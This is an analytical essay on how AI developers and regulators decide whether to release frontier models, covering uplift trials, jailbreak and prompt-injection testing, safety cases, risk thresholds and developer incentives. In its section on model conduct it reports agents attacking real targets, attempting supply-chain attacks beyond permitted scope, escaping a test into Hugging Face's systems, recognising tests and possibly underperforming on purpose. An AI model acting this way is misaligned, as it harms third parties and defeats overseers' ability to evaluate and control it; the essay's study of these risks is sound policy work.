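A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, usually giving both groups internet access, and compare the groups' results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in summer 2025 in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. Among those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but chance could explain the difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate or more than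 doubled it.

Results were very different for tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants were not using the models to their full ability.

The two studies used different people and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits OpenAI's guess that hands-on skill is the main obstacle for a novice. It also casts some doubt on using written questions to measure that skill, since people can get good answers from a model and still fail in the lab.

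Volunteers in trials work on harmless stand-in tasks, so they may try less hard than a determined attacker or give up sooner. The larger problem for a gate is that trials are slow. The laboratory trial took a summer, and by the time the results came out, developers had released stronger models. A government with 30 days to examine a model cannot run a trial like this, so it has to rely on trials of older models and guess how much has changed. OpenAI does something similar when it treats Astra as dangerous in biology while noting that further laboratory studies might change its mind.

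### Attacks on safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, its release depends on whether its safeguards work. Testers try to defeat them with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get help the model should refuse, or "prompt injections", which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads during a task.

OpenAI tests its models by attacking them with other AI models. For one set of jailbreaks, it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks. The company switched off its classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, so these results cover only one layer of protection. The security firm Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards on, using 1,810 selected prompt injections. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against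 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own prompt-injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of getting through at least once, and 1,000 attempts would give an 88% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying. But attackers can share a method that works, and testers can measure only the methods they have thought of. Any safeguard test completed in January 2026 would have missed the automated technique that AISI announced that February, which produces jailbreaks able to defeat even the best-defended systems on many different requests.

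### Tests of the model's own conduct

The tests so far concern people who misuse a model, but an agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 AISI ran a routine hacking test with open internet access and some safety filters off, conditions AISI uses to find out what a model can really do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

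AISI then simulated similar situations to test OpenAI's models. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for attempts to plant malicious code in software that a target depends on. The model was given a hard hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, notes on earlier failed attempts, and what looked like an accidental connection to the internet. Another AI model simulated the network, the websites and the people. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers turned off.

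Astra tried to get malicious code into an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs ran out of time while Astra was still trying to create a fake account, so the true rates could be higher. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, it asked for permission in 82% of runs. An automatic message told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of bounds cut the attacks in those scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

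OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. The company gave them extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

All these results can be correct. OpenAI's trap consisted of two planted services, and OpenAI warns that a zero there is limited evidence about other tasks. AISI modelled its scenarios on known incidents and gave the models a whole simulated internet. Astra may be better behaved than Sol in an office and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. AISI's result is more relevant to deciding whether to let Astra run security tests, while the replayed tasks are more reassuring for a company that wants help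 with ordinary coding. None of these figures measures how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary public use.

A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, either well because it expects someone to be watching or badly because it treats nothing as real. Souly and colleagues suspect the second effect explains some of Astra's attacks. They are still worried, because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and its grounds for suspicion were sometimes false, as when it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

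Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. People deciding whether to release a model can still use results like these to learn what it can do, but they have much less reason to treat the rates as a forecast of how it will behave after release.

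### The time and access testers get

Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days, it could run large numbers of tests while reading the model's reasoning. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare how often Astra recognised tests with how often the older GPT-5.5 did. AISI also had limited time and did not finish testing whether Astra, as an agent, could evade monitoring. Up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the model's long hacking runs.

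OpenAI's system card, published on the day of release, reported that Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of an early version of AISI's supply-chain simulation. OpenAI had only these early results from the simulation when it decided to release the model. AISI then made the simulation more realistic and announced the 29% figure on 28 September, 25 days after the public got the model. The two versions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the rate didn't fall, as it might have if Astra had been attacking only because it noticed mistakes in the simulation.

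The kind of access also limits what testers can conclude. Testers with an ordinary customer's access evaluate the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal may hide an ability that a later jailbreak reveals. With the safeguards off, they learn more about the model's ability but nothing about how well the safeguards protect the public. SecureBio had both kinds of access to Astra, as well as a helpful-only version. Some outside testers work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's.

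### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A decider who receives a pile of test results also needs to know why they support release. A safety case supplies the reasoning, in the form of a claim, an argument and evidence. OpenAI did not present its conclusion about Astra and advanced biology as a safety case, but it fits the form well:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Astra does not help an expert enough to create a highly dangerous new biological threat. |
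| Argument | Such work needs skill at biological design. Four prediction tasks stand in for that skill, and a model that falls short on all four probably lacks it. |
| Evidence | Best scores of 0.53 on altered virus shells (threshold 0.60), 0.40 on protein mutations (0.60) and 0.45 on how coronaviruses enter cells (0.75). On viral evolution, where lower is better, 12.58 (threshold 9.40). |

Writing the argument out this way makes it easier to criticize. A critic can accept every score and still deny that predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve has much to do with designing one that infects people. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks are stand-ins. It also found the thresholds hard to set and based three of the four partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The argument also depends on the testers having brought out the model's full ability, which the scores alone cannot establish.

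AISI has published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and an example case for safeguards against misuse. Templates help reviewers spot a missing step, but the developer still chooses the evidence. A developer that wants to release a model decides which threats to consider, which tests to run, where to set the thresholds and when to retire a test. It can do this honestly and still favour the answer it hopes for. In its summary of the Astra release, OpenAI says that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it acts more as its developer intends. AISI's finding of supply-chain attacks appears much further down in the same document.

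OpenAI published that finding and the results of the two biology tests it was retiring, so a careful reader could form a different view. A reviewer who receives only the finished case cannot tell what the author left out. The reviewer would also need to see the full list of tests the developer ran, or have the power to order new ones.

OpenAI has rated Astra's hacking ability Critical, its highest level, so it can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. Its case for release has to rest on the safeguards and the model's conduct, where the evidence goes out of date fastest and the testers disagree most.

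## How much evidence is enough to release

Tests seldom settle whether a model is dangerous. They raise or lower the estimated chance of disaster, and someone then has to decide how low is low enough to release the model. The acceptable level depends on what people would lose by going without the model.

### The release threshold

Call the benefit of releasing a model B, the harm that a dangerous model would do H, and the probability that this model is dangerous p. Holding the model back brings neither the benefit nor the harm. Releasing it brings, on average,

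B − p · H

which is above zero when

p < B / H

Release makes sense only if the probability of danger is at most B/H, the ratio of the benefit to the harm. That threshold is 25% if the harm would be four times as large as the benefit, and 2.5% if it would be forty times as large.

H is an average over everything that might follow the release of a dangerous model, including cases where nobody with bad intentions uses it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or their targets may have improved their defences.

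The benefit of a release is no easier to estimate. Shipping regulators have used aviation figures to work out how much benefit justifies one expected death, counting airlines' revenue as the benefit. The same method could undervalue AI, since a scientific advance may add little to the revenue of the company whose model made it possible.

Ziosi and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. Climate planners often test each option against many plausible futures instead. A decider can still use the threshold in this approach by calculating it for several guesses about H and checking whether the decision changes. If release makes sense even when the harm is a hundred times the benefit, the decider doesn't need to know the exact ratio.

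### What a passed test is worth

Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a dangerous ability. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones. If the testers put less effort into elicitation, the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and the results look like this:

| | Strong elicitation | Weak elicitation |
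|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Dangerous models that fail | 80 | 40 |
| Safe models that fail | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 47% | 31% |

If the harm is forty times the benefit, the threshold for release is a 2.5% chance of harm. A model that passed the strong test is below that threshold, and one that passed only the weak test is above it. The decider should therefore release the first and hold the second, though the developer could announce a pass in both cases.

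Even with the strong test, a small error in the starting probability can change the decision. If that probability were 11% instead of 10%, a model that passed would have a 2.7% chance of being dangerous and should not be released. Nobody can estimate the starting probability for a new kind of model that precisely. Someone deciding this close to the threshold needs more evidence, or better safeguards to reduce the harm.

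A model that fails the strong test has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so just over half of these holds are false holds. Releasing such a model would still be far too risky at these stakes. The sensible response to a failure is to find out more or add safeguards.

Developers can allow for weak elicitation by leaving a safety margin. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The EU's Code of Practice also requires a margin, which should cover weak elicitation, abilities the model gains after the assessment, and ways around the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these margins among the ways companies' frameworks differ, so one company could release a model that another would hold back on the same score.

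### What a clean record can prove

Sometimes the evidence is a long run of trials in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

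r ≈ 3 / n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. With 3,000 such trials, the bound falls to 0.1%. Even if OpenAI's monitor had flagged none of the 54,218 coding tasks that the company replayed with GPT-6 Astra, the true rate of serious misconduct could have been as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, a service handling ten million tasks a day would have about 550 such cases daily.

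Testing alone cannot establish that a very rare harm is rare enough. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate.

Engineers estimate such risks by breaking an accident into steps. Nuclear analysts trace an accident back to its possible causes, follow each initial fault forward to its possible outcomes, and combine the estimated probabilities. This works only if they know how the failures are related. Suppose two safeguards each stop 99% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through, but if the same attacks defeat both, one in 100 does.

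The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble what will happen after release, but an attacker whose first prompt fails will look for a different kind of prompt. A thousand test prompts built from ten known jailbreak methods may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, which would put the bound at 26%. An eleventh method might still work nearly every time. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

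To judge safeguards against attackers, it is more useful to know how much effort a successful attack takes. For models that could help people make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent." Testers could support that case by recording how long skilled attackers needed and how quickly the developer noticed them. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

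### Who has to prove what

The threshold suggests who should bear the burden of proof. With a starting probability of 10% and a threshold of 2.5%, an untested model is held until someone shows that the probability is below 2.5%. If the harm were only four times the benefit, the threshold would be 25%, and anyone who wanted to stop the same model would have to show that the probability was above 25%. High stakes therefore favour putting the burden on the developer.

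Anthropic's policy recommends that, at each of four capability thresholds, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them on its own.

A developer only has to bring the probability of harm below the threshold, not prove the model harmless, and in the example above, one good test was enough. In practice, developers rarely say what probability they are aiming for. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover what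 companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

Vague wording can make it unclear whether a risk estimate meets a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have a severe and pervasive tendency, unknown to the company, to act against its intentions. That estimate would meet a 2.5% threshold if "very unlikely" means 1%, but not if it means 5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

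The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, doubts that companies could meet a real burden of proof. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that in mature fields the worst accident would be far less severe than extinction, and the system being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. An AI model could subvert its assessment by underperforming on purpose.

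Developers can partly address this by assuming the model has the ability and relying on safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking skills. That approach protects better against a model that underperforms on ability tests than against one that behaves well only when watched.

### Numerical limits or capability thresholds

A regulator could make the standard clearer by setting what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, a numerical limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. In Britain's nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, a rule common in such industries requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

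AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which define the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that in many cases their frameworks don't explicitly link those abilities to real-world effects. OpenAI's framework partly makes this link. It defines severe harm at about the same level as California's law, and OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. But its tiers for classifying models describe abilities and set no maximum probability of harm.

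A numerical risk limit lets decision-makers compare hacking risks with biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths. It also makes it harder for a company to estimate the risk first and then decide that amount is acceptable.

Measuring whether a model meets the limit is difficult. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack each year, and 20 groups a year would seriously attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a success rate that low would take a trial with 60,000 participants and no successes, whereas the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices had 153 participants.

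Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, and treating them as only one input to the release decision. The developer or regulator first chooses a limit, then maps the ways a capability could lead to harm and estimates how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. Testers then check whether the model has reached that level, since they can measure capability more reliably than risk.

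Basing capability thresholds on explicit risk limits still requires guesswork, though at an earlier stage, because past incidents provide little data and neither companies nor governments have all the relevant knowledge. But a threshold set without a risk limit also depends on guesses about harm, and those guesses go unstated. Writing them down lets others challenge them.

A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A regulator could make this harder by checking the figures, or by having separate experts estimate each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that nobody controls the final number.

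Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developer to answer for every consequence. A regulator can deal with this by applying the limit only to chosen scenarios, such as single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held responsible.

Agreeing on the risk limit itself is harder. Existing limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies already set a limit implicitly whenever they release a model, and that regulators have more legitimacy to set it.

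The methods have improved since. Ziosi and colleagues describe one that splits an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step without AI, and uses benchmark results to adjust the estimates for a particular model. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risks. Numerical limits may become practical for hacking first, since there is far more data on ordinary cyberattacks than on engineered pandemics.

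### Total risk or added risk

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, holding back another may prevent little harm. It therefore makes sense to count only the harm that release would add, which companies call marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) applies the same idea when choosing which risks a framework should cover, and favours those where a model offers more than existing tools.

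Decision-makers who exclude harm that would happen without the release must also exclude benefits that would happen without it. If a rival's model already gives attackers most of the help they need, it probably does the same for hospitals. Comparing only the added harm with the whole benefit would make the release threshold too lenient.

The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's policy suggests the best models of 2023 as a baseline for novel weapons. These baselines are fixed, but a baseline of whatever is already available rises with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If a limit allows each release to add one percentage point of risk and ten releases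 each add 0.9 points, the total rises by nine points without anyone breaking the limit.

The discussion of a forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* includes an example with three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%, and stopping one developer would reduce it only to 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that it added about three percentage points to the risk.

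*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks let the company weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with less protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows this only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

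The first condition is hard to verify. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Accidents such as harmful medical advice become more common as more people use poorly protected models, whoever makes them. The company must also judge the abilities and safeguards of a competitor's model from the outside, although it struggles to measure those of its own models.

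European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. An AI company that compares itself with a careless rival uses a much lower standard.

The best argument for considering competitors is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 to justify dropping its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It believed that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research.

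In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a report that admits high risk while defending a release. They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably because the old promise had an escape clause. It applied when competitors had weaker protections, and would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small.

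Under its current policy, Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on how much risk Anthropic would add to what others have already created, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This makes sense because a company in the lead cannot claim that someone else has already created the danger. But when several companies are about equally advanced, each can cite the others as a reason to proceed, so somebody has to keep track of the total risk.

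### When waiting is worth the cost

The release threshold compares releasing a model with never releasing it. A decider can usually also wait, test some more and then choose.

A model that passed the strong test has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. With the harm still at forty times the benefit, that is just low enough for release, but the average gain is only 4% of B. If a second test is just as good and makes its mistakes independently, 733 of the 830 models that passed the first test would pass again, and only four of those would be dangerous. Releasing only those 733 would raise the average gain to 69% of B across all 830. The second test is therefore worth running if the delay loses no more than 65% of the model's benefit, even though the first pass was enough to justify release.

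A repeat by the same team with the same prompts would be much less useful, because it would probably miss the same dangerous models. A test is also useless for the release decision if no result could change that decision. If the starting probability that the model is dangerous were 0.1%, a failure on the strong test would raise it only to 0.8%, and the decider should still release the model.

Waiting is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them afterward. With a hosted service, it can learn from early use and still restrict or withdraw the model.

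How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on its competitors. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January to strengthen its security and safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. That delay came before training, but a company that holds back a finished model also loses time against its competitors.

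When a similar model is already on sale, the public loses little if a developer delays release to do more testing, because people can use the other model. The developer loses more, because its customers can switch. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to stop testing too soon.

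## The developer as its own gatekeeper

The company that builds a model usually decides whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules for making that decision, and each company can change its own rules.

### Who tests, who recommends and who signs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model rated High could make an existing danger much worse, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development too. The framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers much smaller harms.

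OpenAI's staff run automated tests on each model the framework covers and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The panel then recommends release, more testing or different conditions.

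OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair, and it can decide without the panel, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither has to approve a release beforehand. OpenAI brings in outside experts when it thinks a release warrants it and can find suitable ones.

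The head of OpenAI's safety department, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, the department now reports to a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer said this would give safety staff an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. It also puts the people who test models under an executive who is responsible for research progress.

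That same month, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stricter routine that followed. A model now needs one safety review after training before staff can use it, and another before public release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, but does not promise that it will.

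Anthropic's process centres on its Risk Reports. Each covers several models, including unreleased ones, so it is less closely tied to a single launch than OpenAI's documents are. Anthropic's August 2026 report bases its case about models acting against the company's wishes on eight numbered claims, and includes Claude's own review of that case. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. OpenAI's framework gives no comparable power to a body outside the company's management and board.

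METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework require a safety case for a model that reaches one, and an internal governance body must find that case adequate before general release. This makes the decision more collective than OpenAI's, but it remains internal to the company.

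Each company's policy also allows it to respond to rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly announce the change. However, its Safety Advisory Group already considers other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and that requires no announcement. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warned that the company's adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, under its current policy, Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first.

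### How the written rules score

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues faulted companies' vague risk limits and gave each of the twelve frameworks an overall score based on 65 criteria. Anthropic came top with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
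|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing risk. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Under most frameworks, a company "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, and it is unclear who could veto a release, though OpenAI's framework is clear about who makes the final decision.

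The ratings predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy and the changes OpenAI made that summer. Companies also get credit for making a commitment, whether or not it is any good. Even so, the low scores mean that outsiders have little to hold the companies to.

### The developer's own threshold

The release threshold B/H counts everyone's gains and losses. A developer deciding in its own interest would count only its own. If it receives a share g of the benefit and bears a share l of the harm, release brings it, on average,

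g · B − p · l · H

which is above zero when

p < (g / l) · (B / H)

If society would accept at most a 2.5% chance that a released model is dangerous, a developer that collects 20% of the benefit and bears 2% of the harm would accept up to 25%. It would release a model that it believed had a 20% chance of being dangerous, and it could do so while reporting its test results honestly.

Liability is one source of l, but it becomes a less adequate restraint as the possible harm grows, because a company can pay only so much. If the harm is $500 billion and the benefit is $12.5 billion, society's threshold is 2.5%. If the company could pay at most $100 billion and there is a one-in-ten chance that a court makes it pay, its expected bill is $10 billion, or 2% of the harm. If the harm were ten times as large, society's threshold would fall to 0.25%, but the company's would stay at 25% because it still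 couldn't pay more than $100 billion.

More lawsuits would bring the developer's threshold closer to society's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". If cases like this raised the chance of paying from 10% to 50%, l would rise to 10% and the developer's threshold would fall to 5%, still twice society's.

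Reputation also raises l, but only for harms that people can trace. Customers will notice if an agent deletes their files, but they may never learn which model helped to design a pathogen. Investors can also reward caution. Anthropic's shares rose 8% when it announced the delay to its next training run, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, though one day's price is weak evidence of what investors want. Some company leaders presumably care about preventing harm for its own sake, which has the same effect as a higher l.

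Rivalry works in the other direction. A company that holds a model back may lose customers who don't return for the next one. Call that loss d. The developer now releases when

p < (g · B + d) / (l · H)

In the example, g · B is $2.5 billion, so a further $2.5 billion in lost business doubles the threshold to 50%. OpenAI has complained of this cost. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to similar standards. OpenAI proposes common standards for every developer, which would reduce d for all of them.

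A developer is too cautious when its share of the harm, l, is larger than its share of the benefit, g. This is plausible because users usually keep most of the value of a new product. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations. A developer that received 2% of the benefit and bore 10% of the harm would have a threshold of 0.5%, five times stricter than society's. Excessive caution is most likely with small, embarrassing harms, such as an offensive answer that makes the news, because the company can easily afford the damages and takes all the blame. The same company could refuse harmless questions about chemistry and still accept too high a risk of an epidemic.

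### Who decides when to stop testing

The threshold also affects how much evidence a developer gathers. In the earlier example, where one model in ten is dangerous, society should run a second strong test even if the delay loses up to 65% of the benefit. A developer with a 25% threshold has no reason to run that test. A model that passed the first test and failed the second would have only a 16% chance of being dangerous, so the developer would release it anyway.

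A regulator could demand more evidence, but the developer would still do the testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this arrangement. An applicant pays for research that gradually reveals whether a product is good, and an evaluator who sees all the same evidence decides whether to approve it. The applicant wants approval whether or not the product is good, and chooses when to stop the research.

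It stops as soon as the evaluator is just willing to say yes. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the regulator approves at 2.5%, and the developer gives up if the estimate climbs to 50%. Honest evidence cannot move an estimate up or down on average, so the chance of approval x must satisfy

x · 2.5% + (1 − x) · 50% = 10%

which makes x 84%. Yet the public gains nothing on average, because 2.5% is exactly the point at which a release does as much expected harm as good.

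If the regulator commits in advance to a stricter limit of 1%, the chance of approval falls only to 82%. Each approved model then brings the public an average gain of 60% of B, so the gate yields about half of B per application. The commitment has to be believable, because a regulator that has not committed would be tempted to approve the model once the estimate reaches 2.5%. A company screening itself faces the same temptation, and nobody can stop it from loosening the limit.

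Henry and Ottaviani assume that the applicant hides nothing. A real developer can hide results, and it can also choose which tests to run and how long to spend on them. In 2025, OpenAI faced reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, replied that automation had allowed "a good balance" (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). He may have been right, since automation can let a developer run more tests in less time, but outsiders could not check.

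The model also contains an argument for self-screening. A strict standard can make applicants abandon good products because the research would cost too much. Henry and Ottaviani found that when evidence is expensive enough, society does best by letting the applicant decide.

### One wrong release is enough

So far there has been only one developer. Imagine instead that six companies each have a similarly dangerous model, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one does is

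1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

The more people who can act alone, the more the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, a team of vaccine researchers accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV, and any of them could publish the discovery.

To bring the group's chance of a wrong release back to 10%, each company would have to cut its own to about 1.7%. A vote would work better, though no such vote exists for AI models. If a model needed clearance from at least four of the six companies, the chance of a wrong release would be about 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference, in which people hold back from acting alone when others with similar information disagree.

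Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use some of the same benchmarks and outside testers and may all miss the same danger. At the extreme, all six would be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 10% again. The curse also matters less when one company is far ahead, because nobody else has a comparable model to release.

The rules about competitors make the problem worse. If frameworks let a company relax its safeguards after a rival's release, the first mistaken release by one company gives the other five a reason to lower their standards.

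### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had equally good tools.

A profit-seeking developer might well do the same, because a restricted release is less costly than a complete hold. Suppose it preserves 30% of the benefit and lets through 5% of the harm. The best choice then depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

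| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best for society | Best for the developer with a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8% | Full release | Full release |
| 1.8% to 15% | Restricted release | Full release |
| 15% to 18% | Complete hold | Full release |
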